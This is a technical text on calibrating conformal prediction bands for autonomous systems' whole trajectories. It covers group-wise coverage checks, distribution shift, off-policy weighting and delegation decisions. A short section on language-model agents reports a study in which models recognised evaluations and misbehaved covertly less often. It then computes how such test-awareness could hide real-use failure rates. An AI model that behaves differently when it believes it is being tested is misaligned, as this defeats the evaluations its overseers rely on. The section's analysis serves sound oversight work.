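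One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group of starting states with probability at least p, and to ignore smaller groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to get this. The owner builds an ordinary conformal band with error level δp. A group with probability at least p and a miss rate above δ would by itself push the overall miss rate above δp, so no such group can exist. For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the band needs 99.5% marginal coverage, which takes at least 199 calibration runs. If the errors are normal and equally variable everywhere, an interval for a single number becomes about 70% wider than the ordinary 90% interval.

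Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. If each individual starting state has probability zero, any method that provides this guarantee for all distributions gives intervals about as long, on average, as the shortest ones with marginal coverage 1 − δp. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for the conditional mean and median, so asking for a typical outcome instead of a range wouldn't avoid the problem.

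These theorems do not rule out conditional coverage when starting states recur. The tamarisk river has 2,187 possible starting states, each with positive probability, so a manager could calibrate each state using only its own runs. But with δ = 0.1 this takes at least nine runs per state, or 19,683 in all, even if the runs are spread evenly. Conditional coverage is also possible under some assumptions about the distribution. Vovk mentions a method that achieves it for linear models with normal errors, and other methods approach it as the data grow if outcomes change smoothly with the starting state.

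The owner can also require coverage only for a limited family of groups. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Balls in d dimensions, which represent "states similar to this one", have VC dimension d + 1. They show that nearly optimal intervals are possible when the VC dimension is far below pn/log²(n) for n calibration runs. If the family can pick out every subset of almost all sets of 2n + 2 points, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is as hard to achieve as before. The first result contains unspecified constants, so an owner can't use it to calculate how many runs are enough.

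### Counting violations by starting state

Since the guarantee doesn't exclude a bad region, the owner has to look for one. Dietterich and Hostetler do this by comparing groups of test runs:

1. Take test runs that played no part in fitting, scaling or calibration, and compute the band for each one.
2. Divide the starting states into groups, preferably before looking at the results.
3. In each group of m runs, count the number v that left the band at any step.
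4. Compute P(Binomial(m, δ) ≥ v), the probability of at least v violations if the group's true violation rate were δ. Flag the group if this is below 0.05.
5. Compare the number of flags with the number expected by chance, which is at most one group in twenty if every group's true rate is δ.

The test was applied to the SQBOXCI bands for both simulated tasks, with 2,000 calibration runs, 5,000 test runs and δ = 0.1.

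For tamarisk, Dietterich and Hostetler grouped the rivers by their numbers of native trees and tamarisks, which gave 36 groups. The test flagged two of them. In rivers with two native trees and two tamarisks, 12.8% of runs left the band. In rivers with seven native trees, all three test runs left it. They expected one or two false alarms from this many tests, and concluded that there was very little evidence of clusters.

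One of the two flags is stronger evidence than the other. About 480 test runs should have started with two trees of each kind. With that many runs, a violation rate of 12.8% or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is unremarkable among 36 groups. Three violations in three runs would occur by chance with a probability of only 0.001, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest that the band may be too tight for this very favourable state, but warn that three runs are a very small sample. Their suggestion is plausible because 2,000 training runs would include only about one that started with a river full of native trees. The state is so rare that it hardly affects the overall coverage, but the band may still be unreliable for a manager whose river is in that state.

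Dietterich and Hostetler also conclude that the tamarisk bands approximate conditional ones well. This is true in only one direction, because the test checks for too many violations and some groups had far too few. In the group of rivers with two native trees and one tamarisk, which should contain about 240 runs, only 2.4% of runs left the band, so coverage was nearly 98% when the manager had asked for 90%.

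Grouping by the number of trees could also hide a cluster of failures. The group with two trees of each kind combines 210 different arrangements. If the band failed mainly for rivers with tamarisks upstream, the group's average would combine those failures with the band's successes for rivers with tamarisks downstream.

### The cluster in StarCraft

The StarCraft results were worse. Dietterich and Hostetler grouped the battles by the number of Blue and Red units, into 96 groups of about 52 test runs each. Blue started with at least ten more units than Red in 21 of these groups, and the test flagged 13 of them. The highest violation rate was 37.7%, for 20 Blue units against 7 Red. They conclude that the bands are not valid in this region and that it isn't safe to treat the StarCraft bands as conditional on the starting state.

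Averaging the published rates shows how well the overall figure concealed this.

| Starting states | Groups | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ahead by ten or more units | 21 | 20.4% |
| All others | 75 | 7.4% |
| All | 96 | 10.2% |

The overall rate is almost exactly the 10% that the operator asked for, but it is twice that when Blue has a large lead.

Dietterich and Hostetler don't explain the cluster. One possible cause is Red's unpredictable reinforcements, which a strong Blue team can destroy for extra reward. In the battle of 18 against 6, the upper limit was +14, and Blue could exceed it if at least nine reinforcements arrived, which happens in about 13% of battles. If this is the cause, Blue did better than predicted in many of the violations, and those would be of little concern to an operator. The published table combines violations of the upper and lower limits, so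 we can't tell from it whether this explanation is right. An owner who repeats the analysis should count the two kinds separately.

### What a small group can show

About 52 runs per group are enough to find the StarCraft cluster but not to measure the rate in any one group precisely. For a group of that size with an observed rate of 37.7%, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 52%. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, because the highest of 96 noisy rates tends to be an overestimate.

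The table gives the power of the test for δ = 0.1. The last column gives the highest violation rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, for a group with no observed violations.

| Runs in the group | Violations needed for a flag | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 20% | Highest plausible rate after no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 63% |
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 14% |
| 52 | 10 | 61% | 5.6% |
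| 100 | 16 | 87% | 3.0% |

With 52 runs, the test misses a group with twice the permitted violation rate about four times in ten, so an unflagged group may still be unsafe. A 0% violation rate in a group of three runs is almost no evidence that the group is safe. It takes 29 runs without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%.

Correcting for the number of tests weakens the test further. A Bonferroni correction for 96 groups raises the number of violations needed to flag a group from 10 in 52 runs to 14, or 27%. Seven of the StarCraft groups exceed that rate, and six of them are in the region where Blue leads by ten or more. This clustering is better evidence than any single flag, because false alarms would be scattered over the table.

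An owner with 500 test runs rather than 5,000 should use a few broad groups, such as snow, low battery and everything else. If the owner notices a possible group they didn't expect in the data, they can test it on fresh runs. An owner without a separate test set can follow Dietterich and Hostetler's advice and check whether the training runs that left the band started in similar states.

### Calibrating each region separately

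Once the owner has found a bad region, Dietterich and Hostetler propose computing separate conformal corrections inside and outside it. With enough data, the owner can divide the states further. Statisticians call this Mondrian or group-conditional conformal prediction. It compares a run's score only with the scores of calibration runs from the same group, so the usual rank argument applies within each group. Vovk proves that the error rate in every group is then at most δ.

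Coverage varies more when groups are calibrated separately, and how much more depends on the size of the smallest group. In StarCraft, 2,000 calibration runs leave 1,900 scores after scaling, of which about 416 belong to the region where Blue has a large lead. The standard deviation of the coverage there would be 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the 20% violation rate that separate calibration would remove. The band would become wider in that region and probably narrower elsewhere. If all 96 groups were calibrated separately, each would have about 20 scores, and the standard deviation of its coverage would be 6.4 points. At δ = 0.01, every group needs at least 99 scores, so 96 groups need at least 9,504.

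The calibration runs must not influence the choice of groups. Dietterich and Hostetler found their region with test runs, so they could still use the original calibration runs to correct the band, but would need new test runs to check the result. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) chooses groups automatically for robots that touch objects. It fits a decision tree to a set-aside part of the calibration data, and the tree forms groups with similar scores. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) also learns regions and gives each its own threshold. Both methods bound the robot's next state, not its whole trajectory.

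The method extends easily to whole trajectories, because each run has a single score. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) applies it to medical data. The paper constructs prediction bands for the changing volume of two brain structures, the hippocampus and the ventricles, with a guarantee for each subgroup of patients.

### Groups that overlap

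Mondrian groups can't overlap, but some snowy mornings are also mornings with a low battery. The owner could form four groups from the combinations, but ten such conditions would give 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty. Barber and colleagues compute the conformal quantile in every sufficiently large group containing the present state and use the largest quantile. This gives the required coverage but can make the intervals very wide.

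*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single threshold q with one that depends on the starting state. Each group G has a number β_G, and the threshold is the sum of these numbers over the groups that contain the starting state. For a snowy morning with a low battery, it is the β_G for snow plus the β_G for low battery. The numbers are found by quantile regression on the scores, which minimises the pinball loss. The regression also includes the new run, whose score is unknown, so it is repeated for each candidate value of that score.

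The guarantee holds because the regression minimizes its loss. Changing β_G slightly moves the threshold for every run in group G and for no others. At the minimum, no such change reduces the loss, so, apart from ties, a fraction δ of the runs in G must have scores above their thresholds. The new run is one of the n + 1 runs in the regression and is exchangeable with the rest, so the probability that its score exceeds its threshold, given that it belongs to G, is at most δ.

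For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues also limit how far the coverage can overshoot:

1 − δ ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − δ + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

With 999 calibration runs, five groups and snow on 10% of mornings, the last term is 5 percentage points, so the coverage on snowy mornings lies between 90% and 95%. If it snows on only 1% of mornings, the term is 50 percentage points, which makes the upper limit useless because it is above 100%. The coverage is still at least 90%, but the band may be much too wide. A randomised version gives exactly 90% in every group.

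Including the new run matters because ordinary quantile regression on the calibration scores alone had noticeably low coverage in simulations with one fitted parameter for every 10 or 20 runs. The method can use SQBOX's scores unchanged, which would replace the fixed multiplier β with one that varies with the starting state.

### Weighting runs by their similarity

A battery at 19% shouldn't get a very different band from one at 21% just because a group boundary falls between them. Instead of using groups, localised calibration gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new one. *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* (Harris and Liu, 2025) applies this method to models that predict whole functions. It weights a calibration run at distance d from the new input in proportion to exp(−λd), so a larger λ makes the calibration more local.

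Their score measures how central an error curve is among the weighted calibration errors. They reduce the curves to single numbers in many different ways, and the score is the lowest centrality they find. The prediction set contains the curves that are central enough. To get a band, they draw random curves from this set and plot the highest and lowest values at each point. The band therefore depends on how many curves they draw, and the set's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the band.

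The weighted method also loses the exact guarantee. Harris and Liu assume that similar inputs have similar error distributions and bound the loss of coverage by a weighted average of the distances. A larger λ reduces this bound but leaves fewer runs with significant weight. If λ is too large, nearly all the weight falls on the new run, whose error is unknown, and the method can't estimate a quantile. Harris and Liu choose λ by cross-validation on the calibration set.

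Harris and Liu tested the method on daily electricity demand in Texas, counting a curve as covered if at most 1% of it lay outside the band. Four versions of the method covered 90.0% to 90.6% of the curves, with typical widths of about 1.8. Five of the six older methods covered at least 85%, with widths of 2.4 to 3.1. But the new method's misses still clustered. Their correlation with the estimated size of the errors was 0.38 to 0.40, no better than for several of the older methods, although it had been close to zero in the simplest simulation. Harris and Liu consider this measure less informative for real data, where the curves differ in shape and not just in how much they vary. The method also needs extra computation for every new prediction, which makes it less suitable for quick decisions.

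Localisation doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular group either. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data with four overlapping groups. The paper's own method and that of Gibbs and colleagues had accurate coverage in the groups, while a localised method and ordinary split conformal prediction did worse. If an owner can name the conditions that matter, it is therefore better to define groups explicitly than to rely on localisation.

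*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) bounds the coverage error within a group G for a method that predicts several future values at once. The bound is proportional to 1/P(G), so it doubles when the group is half as common. It therefore gives no guarantee for a single starting state. One part of the bound also falls slowly with the number of runs n, as n^(−ζ/(2ζ+d)), where ζ measures smoothness and d is the number of input variables. With ζ = 1, halving that part takes 8 times as many runs for one variable and 512 times as many for seven.

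## Checking that the calibration runs represent the task

The search for bad regions uses test runs from the same source as the calibration runs. A band can therefore pass the search and still fail on the real robot, for instance if all the runs came from a simulator without crowds. Dietterich and Hostetler's experiments used only simulated data, so if a manager used the tamarisk band on an actual river, the guarantee would apply only to the simulator.

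### What has to stay the same

For an autonomous system, exchangeability (the condition that the order of the runs carries no information) comes down in practice to five conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of starting states | The owner calibrates in June and presses GO in January | Compare the recorded starting states with those of recent mornings |
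| Same environment | The simulator leaves out crowds | Make some real runs and compare their scores with the calibration scores |
| Same policy | A software update arrives after calibration | Log the software version and settings with every run |
| Same behaviour measure | A new battery gauge reads five points higher | Run both gauges side by side for a few trips |
| No dependence between runs | The robot keeps learning, or starts each trip with the charge left over from the last | Plot the scores in the order of the runs and look for trends and streaks |

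The last condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since an unknown fault that affects every run alike leaves them exchangeable. Learning between runs breaks exchangeability, because run 5 then differs from run 500. If the robot only gets better, the old scores are too large and the band is wider than it needs to be. But a robot that learns to walk faster may also become more erratic, which could make the band too narrow.

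The policy is the easiest item to check. The environment is the hardest because it includes people, who can react to the policy. In the StarCraft battles, Blue always sends all its units straight at Red. A human opponent would notice this after a few battles and prepare an ambush. On campus, pedestrians who step aside for an unfamiliar robot may stop doing so after a month. The software is unchanged in both cases, so comparing versions wouldn't reveal the problem.

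The scores of a few real runs might show whether the calibration runs represent the task. If the real runs are exchangeable with a large calibration set, each real score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list of calibration scores. The average position of 20 real scores should then be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. An average above 61% would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Averaging positions uses the data better than counting how many of the 20 runs leave the band, but it can't detect problems caused by conditions that didn't occur during those runs. If it snows on 5% of mornings, 20 runs on different mornings will include no snow 36% of the time.

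### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Let ε be this distance between the distributions of a calibration run and the deployed run, and suppose the deployed run is independent of the calibration runs.

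For any given calibration set, the band is already fixed before the deployed run starts. "The run stays inside this band" is therefore a single event, and its probability differs by at most ε between the two distributions. Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, at least 85% of deployed runs stay inside the band. Suppose the owner calibrated at exactly 95% in June, and in January it snows on one morning in ten while the other mornings are like June. Then ε is at most 0.1. If every snowy run leaves the band, the coverage is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, which is close to the 85% bound.

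For long trajectories, the bound can also be far below the actual coverage. If a run has 50 steps with independent, normally distributed errors, and a worn wheel shifts every error by 0.2 standard deviations, the distance is 0.08 for one step but 0.52 for the whole run. This lowers a 90% guarantee to 38%, although the actual coverage of a band with equal limits at every step drops only to 88%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, explain how to avoid much of this looseness by using the distance between the distributions of the scores, which can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of the complete data. Changing the floor's colour alters every camera image, but if the robot walks as before, the scores have the same distribution and the coverage doesn't change.

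The owner can estimate a lower bound on ε by training a classifier to tell calibration runs from recent ones and testing it on fresh examples, half of each kind. No classifier can be right more than (1 + ε)/2 of the time, so 60% accuracy means that ε is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. But 50% accuracy doesn't mean that ε is zero, because a better classifier might find a difference.

### Drift within the calibration set

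The simple bound requires all the calibration runs to come from one distribution. If the robot's joints wear out gradually, every run has a slightly different one. Barber and colleagues prove a bound for this case, and in fact for any dependence between the runs. They give calibration run i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and let d_i be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of runs and the same sequence with run i and the new run swapped. Then

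loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

With equal weights, this covers the ordinary method. If the runs are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and no coverage is lost. For independent runs, d_i is at most 2ε_i − ε_i², where ε_i is the distance between run i and the new run. In the January example, this formula allows a loss of up to 19 points, so the simple bound of 10 points is better when the calibration runs share one distribution.

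The weights help when recent runs resemble the next one more than old runs do. Suppose the distance from the new run grows by 0.0005 with each run further back, so the oldest of 500 runs has a distance of 0.25. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is about 23 percentage points. If the latest run has weight 0.98, the one before it 0.98², and so on, the bound is about 5 points.

Giving older runs less weight makes the usable calibration set smaller. The method treats the new run's unknown score as infinity and gives it a weight of 1. If the weights shrink by 2% with each earlier run, the calibration runs' weights add up to at most 49. The infinite score therefore always has at least 2% of the total weight, so the method cannot produce a finite 99% band however many runs the owner has.

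Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage of the ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage of the weighted ones stayed close to it. The weights have to be fixed beforehand, as Angelopoulos and colleagues also require in their textbook version of the theorem. An owner who tries several weightings and keeps the one with the narrowest band loses the guarantee.

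### Weighting for different starting states

If only the starting states have changed, and the owner knows how, it is possible to restore the full coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration run by w(X), the probability of its starting state under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. For a new starting state x, calibration run i gets the share

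w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_N) + w(x)),

and an infinite score gets the share w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − δ. The owner of an SQBOX band would only have to replace β with this weighted quantile.

Suppose 5 of the owner's 100 calibration runs took place in snow, and in January half of all mornings are snowy. A snowy run then has weight 0.5/0.05 = 10, and a clear one 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. On a snowy morning, the infinite score and each snowy run each get 9.1% of the total weight. For δ = 0.1, q is the largest or second-largest calibration score, and for δ = 0.05 the band is infinite. By a common measure, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 weighted runs carry about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

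The method requires that runs from a given starting state turn out as they did before, and that the old conditions include every starting state that occurs under the new ones. If all the calibration runs took place in June, the owner cannot learn what the robot does in snow by weighting them differently.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90%. They created a shift by sampling some test cases more often than others.

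| Method and test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, with the shift | 82.2% |
| Weighted, with the true weights | 90.8% |
| Weighted, with estimated weights | 91.0% |

The estimated weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives a starting state the probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels out. The owner therefore needs a list of January's starting states but no January runs. In this test, logistic regression and a random forest reached the same average coverage, but the forest's intervals were sometimes much longer. In about 2% of cases the forest also gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

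A robot's starting state may include a camera image, and it is nearly impossible to estimate how much more likely a particular image has become. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the problem is easier when a simpler variable causes the whole shift. If January differs from June only in how often it snows, and snowy mornings look the same in both data sets, the ratio for the image equals the ratio for snow, which the owner can calculate from a weather record.

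### Widening the band for a bounded shift

Weighting won't help with a simulator whose floors are less slippery than the real ones, because the same starting state leads to different runs in simulation and in reality. If the owner can justify an upper limit on ε, the simple bound suggests compensating by calibrating at error level δ − ε instead of δ. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the owner computes a 95% band and can rely on 90% coverage. This raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 9 to 19 and makes an interval for a single normally distributed number 19% wider. If ε is as large as δ, the band is infinite.

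*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a robust correction of this general kind to predict whether a run will meet a formal requirement. The score is the predicted margin by which a run meets the requirement minus the actual margin, so an upper limit on the score gives a lower limit on the actual margin. The calibration and test runs came from different distributions, and only the robust version reached the 80% target.

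It is hard to find a limit on ε that someone else would believe. Real runs can supply one, but it takes many of them. The band depends on the scores only through whether they exceed q, so the owner needs to know the proportion of real scores below each possible threshold. By a standard inequality, estimating that proportion to within five percentage points at every threshold, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 real runs. An owner with that many real runs can calibrate on them directly and no longer needs a limit on ε.

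It is usually better for the owner to fit the quantile functions and scales on thousands of simulated runs and keep the real runs for calibration. Errors in the fit make the prediction regions wider but do not reduce coverage, and nine real runs are enough for an average guarantee of 90%.

### When the policy has changed

After a software update, an owner with a simulator should run the new policy in it. If the owner has no simulator and the new policy is too dangerous or expensive to try, off-policy weighting is an option.

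*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, by Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, applies the weighting of Tibshirani and colleagues to the total reward of a run. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition and reward probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so its part cancels in the ratio, which leaves

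π(a₁|x₁)/π_b(a₁|x₁) × … × π(a_H|x_H)/π_b(a_H|x_H),

where π is the new policy, π_b the old one, and a_t and x_t are the action and state at step t. The method needs the action probabilities of both policies but no model of the world. The old policy must also have had some chance of producing every run that the new one could produce. A robot that always takes the same action in the same state never shows what would have happened otherwise, so its records are useless for this purpose.

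The product causes problems in long runs because it varies so much from run to run. Suppose there are ten possible actions. The old policy picks a random action 40% of the time and the best one otherwise, while the new policy picks a random action only 15% of the time. When the robot takes the best action, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's is 0.865/0.64 ≈ 1.35. For any other action it is 0.015/0.04 ≈ 0.38. After 40 steps the product can be as large as 170,000, but in most runs it is close to zero. If each run is weighted by this product, 1,000 runs of 20 steps have an effective sample size of about 19. With 40 steps, the same calculation gives less than one.

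If the new policy picks a random action 35% of the time, the largest product after 40 steps is only about 15. Off-policy weighting can therefore work for a small adjustment to the policy, but rarely for a new one.

Foffano and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the products over all runs with the same starting state and total reward, which is enough because their interval concerns only the total. An owner could probably do the same with a band's score instead of the reward, though their experiments don't cover this. Estimating the averages takes a lot of data, since the paper's bound on the number of runs needed for each pair of starting state and reward grows with the square of the largest possible product. Training a neural network to estimate them doesn't avoid this, because nearly all the products are close to zero and most networks learn to output zero. If the estimates are wrong,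 coverage can fall by up to half their average absolute error, which follows from the same total variation step as the simple bound.

They also found that the choice of score affects the width. The usual quantile score centres the interval on the old policy's predictions, so the interval must be very wide to include the results of a much better or worse policy. Computing separate corrections for the lower and upper limits lets the interval shift. In simulations of a shop restocking its inventory over 20 or 40 days, this gave narrower intervals than the usual score. In the 40-day simulations, the coverage of a comparison method without a conformal guarantee fell quickly as the difference between the policies increased.

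A change in the behaviour measure is the easiest of these breaches to repair. An owner who kept the complete logs, and not just the scores, can recompute the behaviour vectors with the new measure in minutes.

### One long run instead of many

A system that never restarts, such as a warehouse robot that has worked for a year, produces one very long trajectory whose steps depend on each other. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, show that calibration is still possible if the states at distant times are almost independent and the distribution of states converges over time. They call the results approximately valid because the guaranteed error rate is the chosen rate plus an extra term, γ.

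Their proof divides the steps into n groups, each made up of m steps that lie n steps apart. The steps in a group are nearly independent if n is large, but a larger n leaves fewer steps in each group. For a prediction set with 90% confidence over the draw of the trajectory, the extra term is

γ = √(ln(n / (0.1 − Tβ(n))) / m),

where T = mn is the length of the trajectory and β(n) measures the dependence that remains after n steps. Take a system in which β(n) = 0.9ⁿ. Choosing n as well as possible gives a γ of about 30 percentage points for 10,000 steps, 10 points for 100,000 and 4 points for a million. A set meant to fail 10% of the time could thus fail 40% of the time after 10,000 steps, as far as the theorem can tell. Lee and Matni write that, to their knowledge, every result for dependent data has such a term unless it makes strong assumptions about structure.

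The assumption about forgetting also rules out some systems. A robot that steers back within seconds after a gust of wind pushes it off course satisfies the assumption, but a battery that permanently loses capacity does not. Dai and colleagues assume stationarity, which is stricter still. Lee and Matni note that even a simple stable system is not stationary if it starts from an unusual state.

Neither method gives a band for a whole task. An owner who wants one could cut the long record into separate tasks and leave gaps between them. If the battery level takes three trips to return to normal after a hard one, using every fourth trip makes the runs nearly independent but discards three quarters of the data.

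### When a planner acts on the band

A band describes how a system behaves if nobody changes its policy in response to the band. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest that a manager whose tamarisk band predicts too high a cost might borrow money to spend more in the early years. That may be a good decision, but it changes the policy, so the manager needs a new band to predict the new plan's cost.

The problem becomes circular when software makes such changes automatically. Suppose a planner sets the robot's walking speed and must keep it at least a metre away from people. At half a metre per second, the band's lower limit on that distance is 1.2 metres, so the planner speeds up. At one metre per second, a new band's lower limit is 0.8 metres, so the planner slows down again. Each band is valid only for the speed at which the owner recorded the runs, but the planner uses it to choose a different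 speed. If the planner acts only on the first band, the robot ends up walking at a speed that the guarantee doesn't cover.

One solution is to treat the planner and its band as part of the policy. The owner freezes the planner and the band it uses, records new runs of the complete system, and calibrates a second band that the planner does not use. This restores the ordinary guarantee but requires another calibration set. The same applies to the method of Ma and colleagues, which trains a policy partly on its own conformal bounds, with a neural network replacing the intervals during training. The final bounds need fresh runs that reflect the states the finished policy visits.

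*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) addresses a related problem, feedback covariate shift, in which the calibration data influence which inputs come next. The weighting of Tibshirani and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it requires the new input distribution to be fixed independently of the calibration data. Weights can still correct for the feedback if the owner can calculate how likely the planner would have been to choose each input if the data had been arranged differently. That is feasible for a planner that follows an explicit formula. The weights don't help when pedestrians walk differently around a faster robot, because the response to a given input has also changed.

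### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions, such as searching files, running code or sending an email. None of the papers discussed so far applies a trajectory band to such an agent. In principle the method needs only runs and a score, so it could work for a narrow, repetitive job like handling refund requests. But developers update these models often, and every update calls for new calibration runs. Many operators also give an agent a spreadsheet to fix one day and a contract to review the next, so there is no stable distribution of starting states to sample from.

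A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The models' written reasoning often showed that they were aware of being evaluated, and experiments that varied this awareness found that it made covert misbehaviour less common. Calibration runs are tests, so an agent may do better in them than in real use. Suppose an agent recognises 30% of its calibration runs as tests and never leaves the band in those. If its overall miss rate is 10%, its miss rate is 14% in the other runs, which are the ones that resemble real use. If it recognises 90% of them, the same 10% could mean that it fails in every real run. Calibrating only on unrecognised runs would solve this if the owner could identify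 them, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Logs of real use are safer calibration data, provided that someone can score them and the model hasn't changed since.

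## Deciding whether to delegate

After a band passes its checks, the owner must still decide whether to press GO. The simplest rule is to define the acceptable outcomes beforehand and delegate only if every value inside the band is acceptable. For example, if the robot must keep at least 10% of its charge and the band's lower limit never falls below 14%, the owner sends it out.

Under this rule, a delegated run can have an unacceptable result only if it leaves the band. The probability that the owner delegates a task and gets an unacceptable result is therefore at most δ.

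That probability is an average over all mornings, including those on which the robot stays at home. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the rule sends the robot out on 100 of 400 mornings. If the robot made all 400 trips, about 20 would leave their bands, and the guarantee allows all 20 to be among the 100 that the owner delegates. The violation rate among delegated tasks could then be 20%. In general, if the owner delegates a share p of tasks,

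violation rate among delegated tasks ≤ δ/p.

The rule tends to concentrate failures among delegated tasks. A band that is too narrow meets the owner's limit more easily, so the rule is more likely to select starting states whose difficulty the quantile regressions underestimate. In the StarCraft experiment, a commander who fought only when Blue led by ten or more units would fight in 22% of battles. The 90% bands failed in about 20% of those battles, compared with the 46% allowed by the bound.

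The owner can ask for a smaller δ. If p is 25%, a 5% bound among delegated tasks requires δ = 0.0125, and so at least 79 calibration runs. But a smaller δ also widens the band, which then satisfies the limit less often. If p falls to 15%, the bound rises to 8.3% and the owner has to reduce δ again.

### Calibrating on the tasks the owner would choose

Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage among cases a user selects may be far below the nominal level. They describe a fix that compares the new case only with calibration cases that are still exchangeable with it after the selection. If the owner's rule depends only on the starting state, such as "no snow and at least 60% charge", the fix is to calibrate separately on runs whose starting states the rule accepts. With 400 calibration runs and p = 25%, that group has about 100 runs, so its coverage varies about twice as much as with all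 400.

A rule that depends on the band is harder to handle, because the calibration scores set the band's width and so influence which tasks the owner accepts. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) allows the selection to depend on both the calibration data and the new cases. Its strictest guarantees hold for a particular set of selected cases, and its weaker ones for a given number of selected cases or for any one selected case. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) instead controls the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss. This suits an operator who chooses from a list of tomorrow's tasks and can tolerate a few failures among those chosen.

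These methods still need exchangeable runs and a selection rule that a computer can replay on the calibration data. An owner who keeps the robot at home because the weather looks bad has no such rule. One workaround is to record a go or no-go judgement before every calibration run and then make the run regardless.

The owner can also bound the failure rate among delegated tasks without new theory. To do this, they freeze the band and the rule, draw new starting states, and run the robot only from those the rule accepts. If 59 such runs all have acceptable results, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. At p = 25%, getting 59 accepted states takes about 236 draws, but the robot doesn't have to run from the other 177.

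### Changing the error level or the policy after seeing the band

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that the guarantee no longer holds if the error level depends on the data, as it does when an owner whose 95% band crosses the limit tries 90% and then 80% until one clears it. The paper instead bounds the whole distribution of the scores at once, so that the statement holds at every level. With 999 calibration scores, a standard inequality gives, at 90% confidence, a true coverage at most 3.4 percentage points below whichever level the owner chooses. This covers an owner who picks one level for all tasks, but not one who picks a new level every morning, since that choice again depends on the starting state.

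Choosing the predictor or policy with the narrowest band on the calibration runs breaks exchangeability, as does tuning a predictor on those runs. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) corrects for this by adding the new case to the data with each possible outcome in turn and repeating the choice each time.

An owner choosing among policies can use the cruder Bonferroni correction, which divides δ, the allowed probability that a run leaves its band, by the number of policies. With five policies and δ = 0.05, each policy gets a 99% band, which requires at least 99 calibration runs per policy. The run then leaves its band with probability at most 5%, whichever policy the owner picks. Alternatively, the owner can pick a policy first and then calibrate its band on fresh runs.

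### A decision with a cost budget

As an example with invented figures, suppose a manager can spend at most 40 units on each tamarisk-infested river over 50 steps and computes a 95% band for the cumulative cost.

| River | Band for the total cost at step 50 | Compared with the budget of 40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 18 | Clears it | Delegate |
| B | 15 to 55 | Straddles it | Refuse, add resources, change the policy or shorten the task |
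| C | 45 to 80 | Misses it | Refuse, or find a cheaper policy |

River A is the easy case. A cost of 22 would fall outside the band but still be well within the budget, so the chance of overspending may be much lower than the chance of leaving the band.

For river C, treatment within the budget would itself be a violation. The manager can therefore make two kinds of mistake: delegating a river that goes over budget, or refusing one like C that would have stayed within it. The combined probability of these mistakes is at most δ. The manager can discover only the first kind, because the cost of treating a refused river is never observed. If the manager refuses 10% of rivers on these grounds, up to half of them could have been affordable. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest that a manager in this position might spend the money on other conservation priorities.

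River B leaves the manager with four options.

- **Refuse.** This protects the budget, but the tamarisk may spread. The band describes only the treated river, so the manager needs a second band, for a policy of doing nothing, to see what refusing would cost.
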